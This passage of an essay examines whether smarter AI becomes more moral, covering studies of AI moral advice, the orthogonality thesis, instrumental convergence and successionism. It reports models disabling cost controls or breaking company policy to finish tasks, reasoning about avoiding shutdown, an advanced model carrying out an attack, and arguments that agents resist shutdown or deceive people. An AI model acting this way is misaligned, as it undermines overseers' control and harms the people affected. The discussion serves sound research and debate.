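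People may also trust the designers. Companies build AI for a purpose, and a participant might reasonably assume that a company able to make OmegaAI brilliant would also make it behave well. Myers and Everett reply that participants made the same inference about Tom, who has no designer, and that the upgrade story mentions only a breakthrough in intelligence. However, the story never specifies OmegaAI's goal. Someone who has only used helpful chatbots will probably assume that its goal is to help people, and so expect a smarter OmegaAI to help them more. Researchers could test this by telling half the participants that OmegaAI works for a children's hospital and the other half that it collects debts. If the debt collector also seemed kinder after its upgrade, trust in good designers couldn't be the reason.

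Seeing a mind in a machine may draw attention away from its makers. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, researchers led some people to see more of a mind in an AI, and those people held the AI more responsible for a wrong and the company less responsible. The evidence is thin because the experiment had only about 100 participants and the result barely reached statistical significance. But it suggests that someone who thinks of OmegaAI as a person may overlook the company.

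Finally, people may generalise from the clever people they know. In his October 2026 column, Rafizadeh says that the most intelligent people one meets tend to be among the kindest, most generous and most peaceful. He thinks they see more readily how cruelty harms other people and, once it sets off a cycle of conflict, the person who was cruel.

His impression may be accurate, but it comes from a selected group of clever people. A professor meets them mostly at universities and dinners, where they have reasons to be pleasant, and is less likely to meet those who run criminal gangs. Clever people also tend to be better off, and it is easier to be generous with money to spare. Even a real link between intelligence and goodness would hold only among humans, who nearly all start life with some sympathy that intelligence can guide. Rafizadeh himself warns against projecting human greed and tribalism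 onto machines that didn't evolve as we did, and the same warning applies to human kindness, which also evolved.

### Judging an AI's moral advice

People can also form an opinion of AI's morals by reading what it writes. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 68 philosophy undergraduates to explain why the acts in ten short scenarios, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or weren't wrong. They chose the best answer for each scenario and paired it with the first answer that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave. Then 286 Americans compared the answers in each pair without knowing that a computer had written one of them.

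These judges preferred GPT-4's answers on seven of ten measures. They agreed more with its answers and thought the author more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous, and a better person. They saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. The preference was consistent but not overwhelming. Out of ten pairs, the typical judge picked GPT-4 as more intelligent three more times than they picked the student, and as more virtuous one more time. Only seven judges suspected that a machine had written any of the answers. After the researchers told them that one had, 80% identified the computer's answers correctly more than half the time.

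Many judges said they recognized the computer's answers by their word choice and length. GPT-4's answers were about a quarter longer than the students', so style may explain some of its high ratings. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that it does. Undergraduates writing a few sentences for a survey are also weak competition, even when researchers choose the best of them.

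In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared an AI's moral explanations with those of ordinary people and found a small advantage for the AI. For a harder test, they took 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and asked 900 people to rate his advice and GPT-4o's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the raters judged the AI's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, with no significant difference in nuance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings need "a grain of salt", given how difficult the questions are.

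GPT-4o may have learned from some of the columns during training, so Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. They also showed the model an example of Appiah's writing so that it would use a similar style. In a pilot study, ordinary people, business students and a small panel of academics and clergy chose the AI's advice over Appiah's 57% of the time without knowing which was which. The academics and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so their preference could easily be due to chance.

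These studies test moral competence, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o did well. But Aharoni's judges went further and called the unseen author a better person. That would be sensible if the author were human, because a person's advice is some guide to their character. Advice is much weaker evidence about the character of a system that learned to write by imitating the writing of many people. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* describes an early version of ChatGPT that argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one life to save five, depending on the wording of the question. It evidently had no settled view, yet its advice affected what people thought was right.

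### Ten commandments from a chatbot

The futurist Jamie Metzl's *Why I Co-Authored a Book with ChatGPT* (2026) is a public example of the hope that AI will bring moral improvement. For a lecture on AI and spirituality, he asked GPT-5 to draw on all of human philosophy and religion and give the ten rules that would create the most love, peace, respect and justice if everyone sincerely followed them. He called its answer "simple and profound". The rules include treating every being with compassion, speaking truthfully, sharing with people in need and valuing wisdom over dominance. They led to his book *The AI Ten Commandments*, which names GPT-5 as co-author.

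Metzl claims that AI can help people live more morally, which doesn't require the AI to be moral itself, just as a dictionary can improve someone's spelling without caring about spelling. The rules are good advice, and most would be familiar to religious and secular people alike. Metzl asked for such rules, and a system that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing is well placed to supply them. The list doesn't help with the harder problem of what to do when the rules conflict, as when a truthful answer would hurt somebody vulnerable.

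Some philosophers have made a more careful case for what they call artificial moral experts, which might help people overcome psychological limits such as bias. *Limitations of Computational Morality* discusses these proposals and cites the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who doubts a similar hope for intelligence, arguing that it is easier for people to use AI to act as if they were cleverer than to become cleverer. The same may be true of goodness. For example, someone who lets a chatbot write their apologies may send kinder messages without becoming kinder.

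### Low trust and high expectations

In polls, most Americans say they don't trust AI to make ethical decisions. This is compatible with the experiments, because pollsters usually ask how good AI is, while Myers and Everett mainly measured whether people expect greater intelligence to make it better. Someone who gives today's AI two out of ten for morals, and expects a far more intelligent one to deserve four, will tell a pollster that they don't trust it, but in the experiments they would be among the people who link intelligence with goodness.

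Many of Myers and Everett's participants seem to have thought this way. In the first two experiments with Tom and OmegaAI, people rated even the highly intelligent OmegaAI as less moral than the average person. It reached the average person's level only in later experiments, when the questions were specifically about moral competence and motivation.

This may also explain why so few Americans expect AI to overtake professionals on complex ethical decisions in the next ten years. The pollsters asked who would do better, so someone who thinks AI will go from much worse than a professional to slightly worse gives the same answer both times. They also mentioned only that ten years would pass, while Myers and Everett told their participants to imagine superhuman intelligence.

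People also judge AI in general differently from a particular piece of its advice. The same Americans who preferred GPT-4's answers in the blind test later said they were fairly unwilling to ask a chatbot for moral advice (an average of 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5). They also thought it fairly unlikely that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence (an average of 2.62).

Meincke and colleagues measured this gap in their main experiment, with 642 people. One group saw only the dilemmas and preferred to get advice from an AI such as ChatGPT, rather than a human expert, 27.4% of the time. A second group read both pieces of advice with their sources labelled and chose the AI's as more useful 46.8% of the time. A third group read them without labels and chose the AI's 53.7% of the time.

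Wording may explain part of the jump from 27.4% to 46.8%, as the researchers acknowledge, because the first group said whom they would rather ask and the second said which advice was more useful. The second and third groups are easier to compare, since they answered the same question about the same advice. Preference for the AI's advice was about seven percentage points lower when people knew that a machine had written it. So some of the distrust in polls is probably a reaction to the words "artificial intelligence", and it may fade as people use AI for personal questions. Distrust of AI as a decision-maker may last longer, because people can ignore a chatbot's advice but not a decision it makes for them.

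### When the inference is reasonable

People can reasonably expect a smarter AI to know more about morality, and to do more good when they already know that its goal is good. If an AI's only aim is to find tumours on scans, a more capable version will save more lives.

It can also be reasonable to infer good motives from intelligence in commercial chatbots. Larger models tend to make moral judgements closer to people's, and companies with the money to make a model more capable can also spend more on training it to behave. Someone choosing between a company's newest chatbot and one from five years ago could reasonably guess that the newest will treat them better. But Mythos 5 shows that this guess can be wrong even for an advanced model from a company that works hard on safety.

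The rule that smarter AI is safer holds only while developers keep doing safety training. Believing that intelligence itself makes AI safe is like noticing that fast cars have good brakes and concluding that speed makes cars easier to stop. The rule would fail for a powerful model if somebody had removed its safety training, or if its makers had skipped that work to beat a competitor. Myers and Everett warn that if voters and politicians think smarter AI is automatically safer, they may stop demanding the safety work that currently makes the belief look true.

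A smarter model may also become different without becoming better. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, with the newer version more willing to override one person's rights for a greater total benefit. The paper suggests that a more logical model may favor utilitarian reasoning because rights are harder to calculate, or that the developers' own ethics may have influenced it. Ahmad and Takemoto found something similar in GPT-4's choices about self-driving cars. Like most people, it preferred to save the larger group, but the number of lives influenced its choices much more than theirs. A utilitarian would call both results progress, while someone who thinks it wrong to kill one patient to save five others would call them a step backwards.

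A more intelligent AI can also imitate good values more easily. In the moral-advice studies, people judged the author's character from a few well-written sentences and had no way to check whether the author would follow its own advice. A more capable AI will write better sentences whatever its goals are.

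## The case that intelligence and goals are independent

Alignment researchers broadly accept that intelligence and goals are independent, according to the online explainer *What is the orthogonality thesis?*. Most people, by contrast, expect a cleverer machine to be kinder. Bostrom (2012) named the independence view the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* and gave its standard wording, describing intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary".

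Bostrom pictured intelligence and final goals as orthogonal, or at right angles, like the axes of a graph on which each point is a possible mind. He thought a mind could exist at nearly every point. If so, becoming more intelligent doesn't push a mind towards any particular goal.

By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers think a fully rational being must also care about the right things. His thesis could therefore be true even if moral truths exist and would motivate any fully rational mind, since a brilliant planner might lack the ability to grasp them.

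Bostrom wanted readers to stop using people as their model of a mind. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem about as different as two people can be, but their brains are nearly identical, and their minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury or its young, because it would have evolved. An AI need not care about any of these, and its only goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi forever.

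Bostrom accepted a few limits. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom's Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong made these limits explicit in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He says the thesis is false if taken literally, and he excludes two kinds of goal. One kind is too complex to use, such as a goal that takes the agent twenty years to look up each time, and the other refers to the agent's own intelligence, such as "I want to be much less efficient". His narrower thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

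### Weak and strong forms

The weak form of the thesis is only that such minds are possible. Yudkowsky holds a strong form, which the explainer quotes as "preferences are no harder to embody than to calculate". Suppose a billionaire offers a factory manager a fortune for every paperclip she makes. She can easily work out that she should buy wire, hire staff, pass inspections and stop for lunch. According to the strong form, a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same reasoning without having to be more complicated or more confused than she is.

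The strong form of the independence claim is about how complicated the mind would have to be, so even if it is true, engineers might not know how to produce the mind they want. Bostrom says in a note that his thesis doesn't imply it would be easy to give a superintelligence a goal that respects people.

Neither form implies that goals and intelligence are uncorrelated in the AI systems that companies build. A house of any size can be any colour, but on some streets all the big houses are white. Takemoto found that larger language models make moral judgements closer to people's, which is compatible with both forms. The explainer warns against reading the thesis as a claim that a real design process is equally likely to produce any set of goals. Bostrom thought that people could often predict an AI's goals, for example from who built it and what they wanted.

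### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong leaves aside the debate about moral truths and asks which AI systems could exist. He counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If a machine ends up making ice cream whatever happens to it, then making ice cream is one of its goals.

Armstrong's first step concerns agents that could exist in theory. Mathematicians have described an ideal agent called AIXI, which collects as much reward as possible whatever the reward is for. Its calculations are too large for any computer to run, but we can imagine AIXI designing a smaller agent that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. Anyone who rejects the thesis has to say that for some goals even this designer would fail, and so would a human society with a million years, vast resources and a strong motive. Armstrong finds this extraordinary,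 and he seems right, at least if intelligence means the ability to reach goals.

The second step is about AI at roughly the human level. Armstrong thinks engineers who could build such an AI could give it a goal similar to any that a person has ever had, if necessary by copying that person's brain. Human goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers. Threats widen the range, because a man with a gun to his head will do almost anything without becoming any less intelligent. Engineers could build a similar threat into a program, in which one part measures progress towards the goal and punishes the other part for falling short.

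The hostage is a good example of how the same skills can serve different goals. But he doesn't adopt the gunman's goal, at least at first, and he will cheat if the gunman isn't looking. Training by reward can have the same weakness.

In the third step Armstrong considers superintelligence, where he thinks the thesis is most vulnerable. It could fail there because some goals might be impossible for any superintelligence that people could build to have, or because every such superintelligence might end up with one of a few goals. He finds the second possibility very unlikely, because it would have to happen even when designers expected it and did all they could to prevent it, as a criminal gang would if it feared its AI would turn honest. He also asks why people who expect an AI's goals to drift from what its designers wanted assume that they will drift towards goodness, when accidents could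 send them in any direction.

Another of his arguments uses an oracle, an AI that only answers questions accurately. Someone could connect an oracle to an ordinary AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The ordinary AI would ask which action leads to the most paperclips and then take it, so together they would act as a superintelligence with that goal. This works only if the oracle answers, and a person who thinks great intelligence brings morality with it will expect the oracle to refuse. But they then have to explain how the oracle could become unable to make predictions, or unwilling to share them, whenever somebody else's goal is bad.

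Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for agents that people could build. He says that for designers it is mainly a warning that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals.

### Paperclips and lives

The mathematics of choice helps to explain why so many researchers find the thesis obvious. In classical decision theory, as Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, explain, a rational agent works out the expected utility of each action and picks the action with the highest:

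EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action and *o* is one of its possible outcomes. P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(o) is the outcome's utility, meaning how much the agent values it. The agent multiplies the two for every outcome and adds up the results.

Suppose one agent wants only to make paperclips and another wants only to save lives. Each has a safe plan and a risky plan. The safe plan has a 90% chance of producing 100 paperclips or saving 10 lives. The risky plan has a 10% chance of producing 200 paperclips or saving 20 lives. A plan that fails achieves nothing. Both agents are poor at prediction and think the risky plan has a 60% chance of working.

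| Agent and plan | Result if it works | Agent's estimate of the chance | Result the agent expects | Real chance | Real average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips, safe | 100 | 90% | 90 | 90% | 90 |
| Paperclips, tempting | 200 | 60% | 120 | 10% | 20 |
| Lives, safe | 10 | 90% | 9 | 90% | 9 |
| Lives, tempting | 20 | 60% | 12 | 10% | 2 |

Both agents choose the tempting plan because its expected result is higher, at 120 paperclips rather than 90 and 12 lives rather than 9. Now suppose both get better at prediction and learn that the plan's real chance of success is 10%. They switch to the safe plan, and their average results rise from 20 paperclips to 90 and from 2 lives to 9, which makes each agent four and a half times as effective. Better prediction changed the probabilities in the formula but not the utilities, so the paperclip agent is no closer to caring about lives.

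The example illustrates the thesis but doesn't prove it, because the formula already separates predictions from goals, and real minds may not. A more intelligent agent would also think of plans that aren't in the table. For instance, the paperclip agent might think of making paperclips from the steel in ambulances.

### Why a paperclip maker might be dangerous

The thesis that intelligence and goals are independent is not in itself a reason for alarm. A superintelligence that wanted only to calculate pi might do so without harming anyone. Bostrom is alarmed because of a second claim, instrumental convergence, which is that a few means are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

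Bostrom lists five things that would help an agent pursue many different goals. An agent can usually do more for its goal if it survives and nobody changes that goal, and it will often benefit from greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. For example, a machine built to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers. People might switch it off, and they are also made of matter it could use. An agent with a modest goal may still keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines one that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could go on acquiring resources to keep checking that there are 32, if this didn't require giving up anything it cared about.

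He also gives exceptions. An agent with reliable advisers may not need to be clever itself. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that people run three claims together here:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
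- Many intelligent agents would actually pursue it.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone arguing that AI systems would seize power has to show that those systems would care too little about the consequences to hold back.

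The bank example is a good reply to anyone who treats an action's usefulness to an agent as proof that the agent will take it. It is less reassuring than it looks, though, because Thorstad's scruples are what prevent the robbery, and an agent that cares only about paperclips has none. So the argument depends on whether real AI systems will have something like scruples, and how strong those scruples will be.

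Researchers have tried to replace this kind of informal reasoning with theorems. Thorstad examines one by Alexander Turner and colleagues, in which an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut itself down for good. If the agent scores 3 points for being shut down and at most 2 for any place in the rooms, it will shut itself down. But if we shuffle the same scores among shutdown and the places in the rooms, the 3 will usually land inside a room, because the rooms contain more places. Most shuffled versions of the agent therefore avoid shutdown.

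Thorstad replies that an agent follows its own scores, whatever the shuffled ones would be. He then replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. By the same counting, most agents would choose Dreamland. If we don't believe that, we shouldn't put much weight on the counting as evidence that agents will resist being shut down. This is a strong objection to using the theorem to predict what agents will do, but it doesn't affect the simpler point that an agent usually can't finish a project after somebody switches it off.

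The philosopher Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends the claim that they will. Tarsney proves that if one option leaves open everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to take it, because the wider option is never worse and is better for some goals. But most real choices make some outcomes possible and rule out others, and he also proves that no such measure of power can rank every pair of options. He thinks the tendency predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power.

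### What today's systems do

Experiments with current models give some support to instrumental convergence, though the behaviour is uncommon. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven realistic office tasks, each with an approved method and a useful shortcut that company policy usually forbade. In one task, the model had to save a training run before cost controls stopped it, and could either request an extension or disable the controls. The models took shortcuts of this kind in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the cases.

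Blocking the approved method raised the rate of rule-breaking by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. The models seem to have broken rules mainly when they couldn't finish the task otherwise, as an agent choosing means to reach a goal would. This doesn't mean they were planning against anyone, since an employee in a hurry might take some of the same shortcuts, such as borrowing another team's budget.

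Training by reward may not steadily strengthen such behaviour. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, put the same 76 prompts to a small open model at 16 points in its training and measured how often its answers included reasoning such as how to avoid shutdown. The rate was 25% after an early stage of learning from example answers, 38% when training on automatically marked tasks began, 46% early in that training and 12% at the end. The decline is clearer than the peak, because the two AI judges agreed on only 55% of the answers at the peak, little better than chance. A small model's written answers are also weak evidence about what a far more capable agent would do.

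### The premise about how AI is built

Even with instrumental convergence, the case for disaster needs a third premise, about the goals developers will actually end up giving AI systems. If developers could reliably build AI that cared about people, the possibility of paperclip makers would hardly matter. Tarsney says the case for catastrophe also requires that developers struggle to be confident, before release, that they have removed a dangerous tendency, and that a superhuman AI with that tendency would do catastrophic harm. He is unsure how hard alignment will be.

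People who think it is hard to give AI human values point out that training can instil a goal nobody intended. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also came to value the keys, and when keys were later plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's story in which a superintelligence is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours, because that is the quickest way to run trials.

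Thorstad doubts that such mistakes will become catastrophic. He asked GPT-4o, an older model, whether it would use Russell's method, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A system that has learned from nearly all of human writing is much less likely than a simple game-playing agent to confuse keys with chests. But the refusal shows that the model knew what people would object to, and the AIs in Bostrom's examples don't lack that knowledge. Mythos 5 carried out an attack even though it could also say that the attack would harm a real person.

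*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) points out that language models have become much more capable in three years, yet concerns about flattery and unsafe use of tools persist. This is good evidence that greater capability doesn't automatically remove bad conduct, as the independence view would lead us to expect, but it doesn't show that the remaining problems are the beginnings of a catastrophe.

### Whether education improves goals

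In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, proposed replacing the orthogonality thesis with a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". If the axes for intelligence and goals meet at slightly less than a right angle, moving along one also takes you a little way along the other, so more intelligence would tend to bring somewhat better goals. He agrees that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some brilliant people care mostly about heroin. But he thinks intelligence and good goals usually go together unless something has separated them.

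His main argument is that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them, by widening their sympathies and helping to end slavery. If goals and intelligence were independent in practice, he says, education would make people better only if they already shared our values, and we should prefer everyone else to stay ignorant.

*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* takes Aaronson's side, but a commenter replies that knowledge helps people achieve the goals they have, and most people already have some moral ones. A doctor who learns that dirty hands spread infection will start washing hers, but a poisoner could use the same fact to make people sick. Aaronson admits that the world would have been better if A. Q. Khan, who helped spread nuclear weapons technology, had never learned how to build the weapons. So he already accepts that teaching can be harmful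 when the pupil has bad goals.

Education sometimes changes what people care about. A slave's memoir can lead a reader to care about people she had never thought of, but only because she already feels sympathy for somebody. An AI that had learned something like sympathy from human writing might respond as she does. The change would then be partly due to its training, and intelligence alone might have had no effect.

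Aaronson also calls the Second World War a civilisation-scale test of the thesis. He says the Allies were more moral and therefore attracted cleverer people, while the Nazis' academics were mostly second-rate. Armstrong disagrees, and his examples of scientists who did evil include Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme, and Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate and fervent Nazi. The winning side also included Stalin's Soviet Union. The Nazis had driven out many of the Jewish scientists who then helped the Allies, so those scientists' choice of side is little evidence that intelligence leads to good morals.

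Since Aaronson grants that the paperclip mind is possible, he and Bostrom disagree mostly about how likely it is. Aaronson estimated around a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, so he wasn't dismissing the danger altogether.

### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon make a more technical objection, that the argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. As they set it out, the argument has two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both, but they think the first is about general intelligence like ours, only greater, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a goal that someone has supplied. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow.

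Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep asking which problem matters now, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. To be dangerous, they argue, a machine that plays the board game Go would have to think like the general. It would have to look beyond the game and realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. They ask why a machine that could do this wouldn't also think that "some things are more important than me winning at Go".

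The general is a better example for the other side. When she gives up a battle, she is still trying to win the war. Her broad view of the war doesn't lead her to ask whether the enemy deserves to win, and if it did, that would be because she cared about something besides victory. A machine could likewise have very broad knowledge and use all of it to win at Go. The argument for danger requires only breadth and skill at reaching goals, so "intelligence" can have the same meaning in both premises.

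Häggström gives much the same answer and describes a case in which a paperclip maximiser would change its goal. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The maximiser accepts because doing so leads to more paperclips.

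The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström replied that a machine that switched for that reason would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. This reply protects the thesis partly by definition, and someone who accepts it can still think that most real AI systems would change their goals in this way.

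Müller and Cannon also say that a highly capable system with only instrumental intelligence could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Systems that mix goals and skills

The agent in the worked example keeps its predictions separate from its utilities, but nobody builds language models that way. Training adjusts one huge set of numbers, which produces the model's knowledge, habits and preferences together. Aaronson asks what ChatGPT's goal is. It could be to be helpful and inoffensive, to predict the next word, both, or neither. The explainer mentions two similar critics, Beren Millidge, who thinks the strong form of the thesis is false for modern machine learning, and Nora Belrose, who thinks the thesis is trivial, false or unintelligible, depending on how one reads it.

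*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises this objection on biological grounds. What an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so values are part of its intelligence from the start. The paper therefore calls an absolute separation between intelligence and values highly unrealistic.

This is a fair description of animals, and probably of language models too. It counts against the idea that engineers could choose any goal and add it to a finished mind. But values that come mixed with intelligence need not be kind. A cat's values are bound up with its intelligence, and they don't benefit mice. Armstrong also anticipated part of this objection, noting that many designs, including neural networks and people, have no separate list of utilities. He based his second step on human motives and the hostage example instead.

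Experiments with trained models suggest that a model's goals can change without much loss of skill. When Betley, Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, it began to praise Hitler but could still write fluent answers. Goals and abilities might still influence each other in training, making some combinations common and others very rare. Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, describes this middle position as a landscape in which an AI's goals can settle in several places but not everywhere. If so, developers would need to find out which of those places are good for people and start the AI near one of them.

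### Why the examples persuade

Tarsney traces the paperclip maximiser to a paper Bostrom published in 2003. The example appeals largely because the goal is so dull. Audiences who grew up on films about evil robots look for hatred, greed or revenge, and the maximiser has none of these. It kills people because they are in the way, just as a builder destroys an anthill. The story also counters the assumption that a superintelligence must have a deep purpose people are too stupid to appreciate, since hardly anyone suspects paperclips are secretly important.

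Armstrong gives a shorter example, which he credits to an online commentator, when he asks how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. Listeners already know the answer, and supplying it themselves is more convincing than hearing it from someone else. The example also starts from a real machine, and listeners can imagine it improving at chess year after year without ever starting to feed anyone.

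Armstrong also shows how much word choice matters. He observes that it sounds plausible that all rational beings built by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" would accomplish the same task. The two claims are nearly the same, but "beings" makes us think of people and "algorithms" makes us think of sorting machines.

The chess question is slightly unfair because a chess computer never learns that anybody is hungry, while a general AI will have read about famines. Someone who thinks moral concern comes from understanding the world, not from skill at a game, can agree about the chess computer and remain just as hopeful. The question works best against people who think any kind of cleverness makes a machine kinder.

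### What the examples cost

The paperclip story is memorable because the AI's goal is so dull, but that dullness also makes it sound silly. A reader commenting on Aaronson's post called it "obviously a farcical example" and suggested worrying about an AI that maximises shareholder value, since companies already want that. People who hear about galaxies full of paperclips may decide that the whole subject is science fiction. An AI that empties pensioners' savings accounts to meet a sales target would also illustrate that an AI can be skilled without being kind, and it would not require anyone to imagine space travel.

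Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, like the superintelligence that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, understands perfectly well what people want, and that knowledge helps it work out whom to deceive. Many people also misread the paperclip story as one about a machine that misunderstands its orders. They think the factory owner wanted some paperclips, the machine took him too literally, and a truly intelligent machine would have known better. Russell's cancer story invites the same misreading because it starts with a human giving an instruction. Müller and Cannon mention the name "singularity paradox" for the puzzle of a machine that is supposedly superintelligent yet too dumb to have common sense.

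The most serious problem is the slide from "possible" to "likely". The post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses people in AI safety of a "switcheroo" in which they defend the modest claim that a hostile superintelligence could exist, which is hard to deny, and then argue as if they had shown that one probably will. It suggests that this may lead people to give AI work too high a priority.

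Bostrom wrote that a machine that cares only about calculating digits of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. That was reasonable in 2012, when people commonly imagined programmers writing an AI's goal by hand, since an instruction to calculate digits of pi is much shorter than a definition of human welfare. It is less convincing now that developers begin by training AI on a vast amount of human writing. Getting a chatbot to care about nothing except pi would probably take a lot of deliberate work.

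Newer arguments for expecting bad goals, such as Paul Christiano's argument that training favours models that aim for high scores, depend on how developers train AI. They do not follow from the range of possible minds alone.

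## Interests and loyalties behind the views

Arguments are only part of why people adopt views about AI. A belief can also spread because it relieves a worry, as when a smoker decides that his grandfather's long life shows cigarettes are harmless. Or it can spread because it flatters the people who hold it or lets them do their jobs with a clear conscience. All three views about AI and human values probably gain supporters in these ways, as does successionism, the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity.

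Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) treats ideas as spreading from person to person, somewhat as genes spread from parents to children. Kulveit believes successionism is false and dangerous, but he mostly sets that question aside and asks why it might spread whether or not it is true.

### The builder who wants to be a hero

Kulveit starts from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that pull against each other. He lists five sources of it, which we can picture in an engineer who trains AI models:

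1. She knows the basic arguments that AI could be disastrous, and she spends her days making it more powerful. She also wants to be the hero of her own story.
2. She values her skills and achievements, and expects machines to make them irrelevant.
3. She finds the thought of human extinction dreadful, so she has a strong incentive to think it unlikely or to see it in a better light.
4. She doesn't want to end up on the losing side of history.
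5. She has learned from the last few centuries that technology usually makes life better, and warnings about AI clash with that lesson.

For a story to comfort someone building powerful AI, it has to let her believe that her work makes her a hero, that she is on the right side of history and that the future will be good. Several stories nearly meet these conditions. She can say that responsible people should build powerful AI before irresponsible ones do, that she must work at the frontier to make AI safe, or that the risk is small. Kulveit thinks successionism is less common than these, but it meets all three conditions, because if AIs are humanity's rightful heirs, even being replaced by them counts as a success.

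Kulveit thinks people usually assemble stories in favour of AI replacing humanity from ideas already in circulation. Some of these make humanity seem less worth saving, such as the claim that people deserve to be replaced for how they have treated animals and the environment. Others raise the standing of AI, such as the views that AIs are our "mind children" and that favouring humans over conscious machines is speciesism, a prejudice like racism. People also draw on the idea that AI will replace humanity whatever anyone does, and on celebrations of strength. Kulveit points out that the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" paraphrases Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto. Chatbots are a new source of such ideas, since some tell users that they are conscious or describe a grand partnership between humans and AI.

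The account is plausible, but Kulveit offers no data for it. He expects the pressure to be strongest among people close to advanced AI development. Researchers could test this by surveying AI engineers and engineers in other fields. One reader of his post doubted that most successionists ever feel the fear or sadness he describes, and suggested that their faith in progress keeps them from considering the dangers. Another reader, who defended a form of successionism, mentioned that they did not work in AI.

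The evidence for the builder's conflict is better than the evidence for the successionist way out of it. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. According to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), Coxon said that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves". Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said developers carry on because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing less responsible companies.

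That is the first comforting story on Kulveit's list, but it doesn't seem to have reassured these people much. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic safety lead, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The story could also be true. If a more careless company would build the same thing a few months later, a careful one might do some good by building it first.

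### Successionists and their critics

Successionism is older than today's AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that the prospect of superior machines alarmed him less than it did many people, because he considered such machines our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form". Robin Hanson later borrowed Moravec's phrase "mind children" for the title of his essay.

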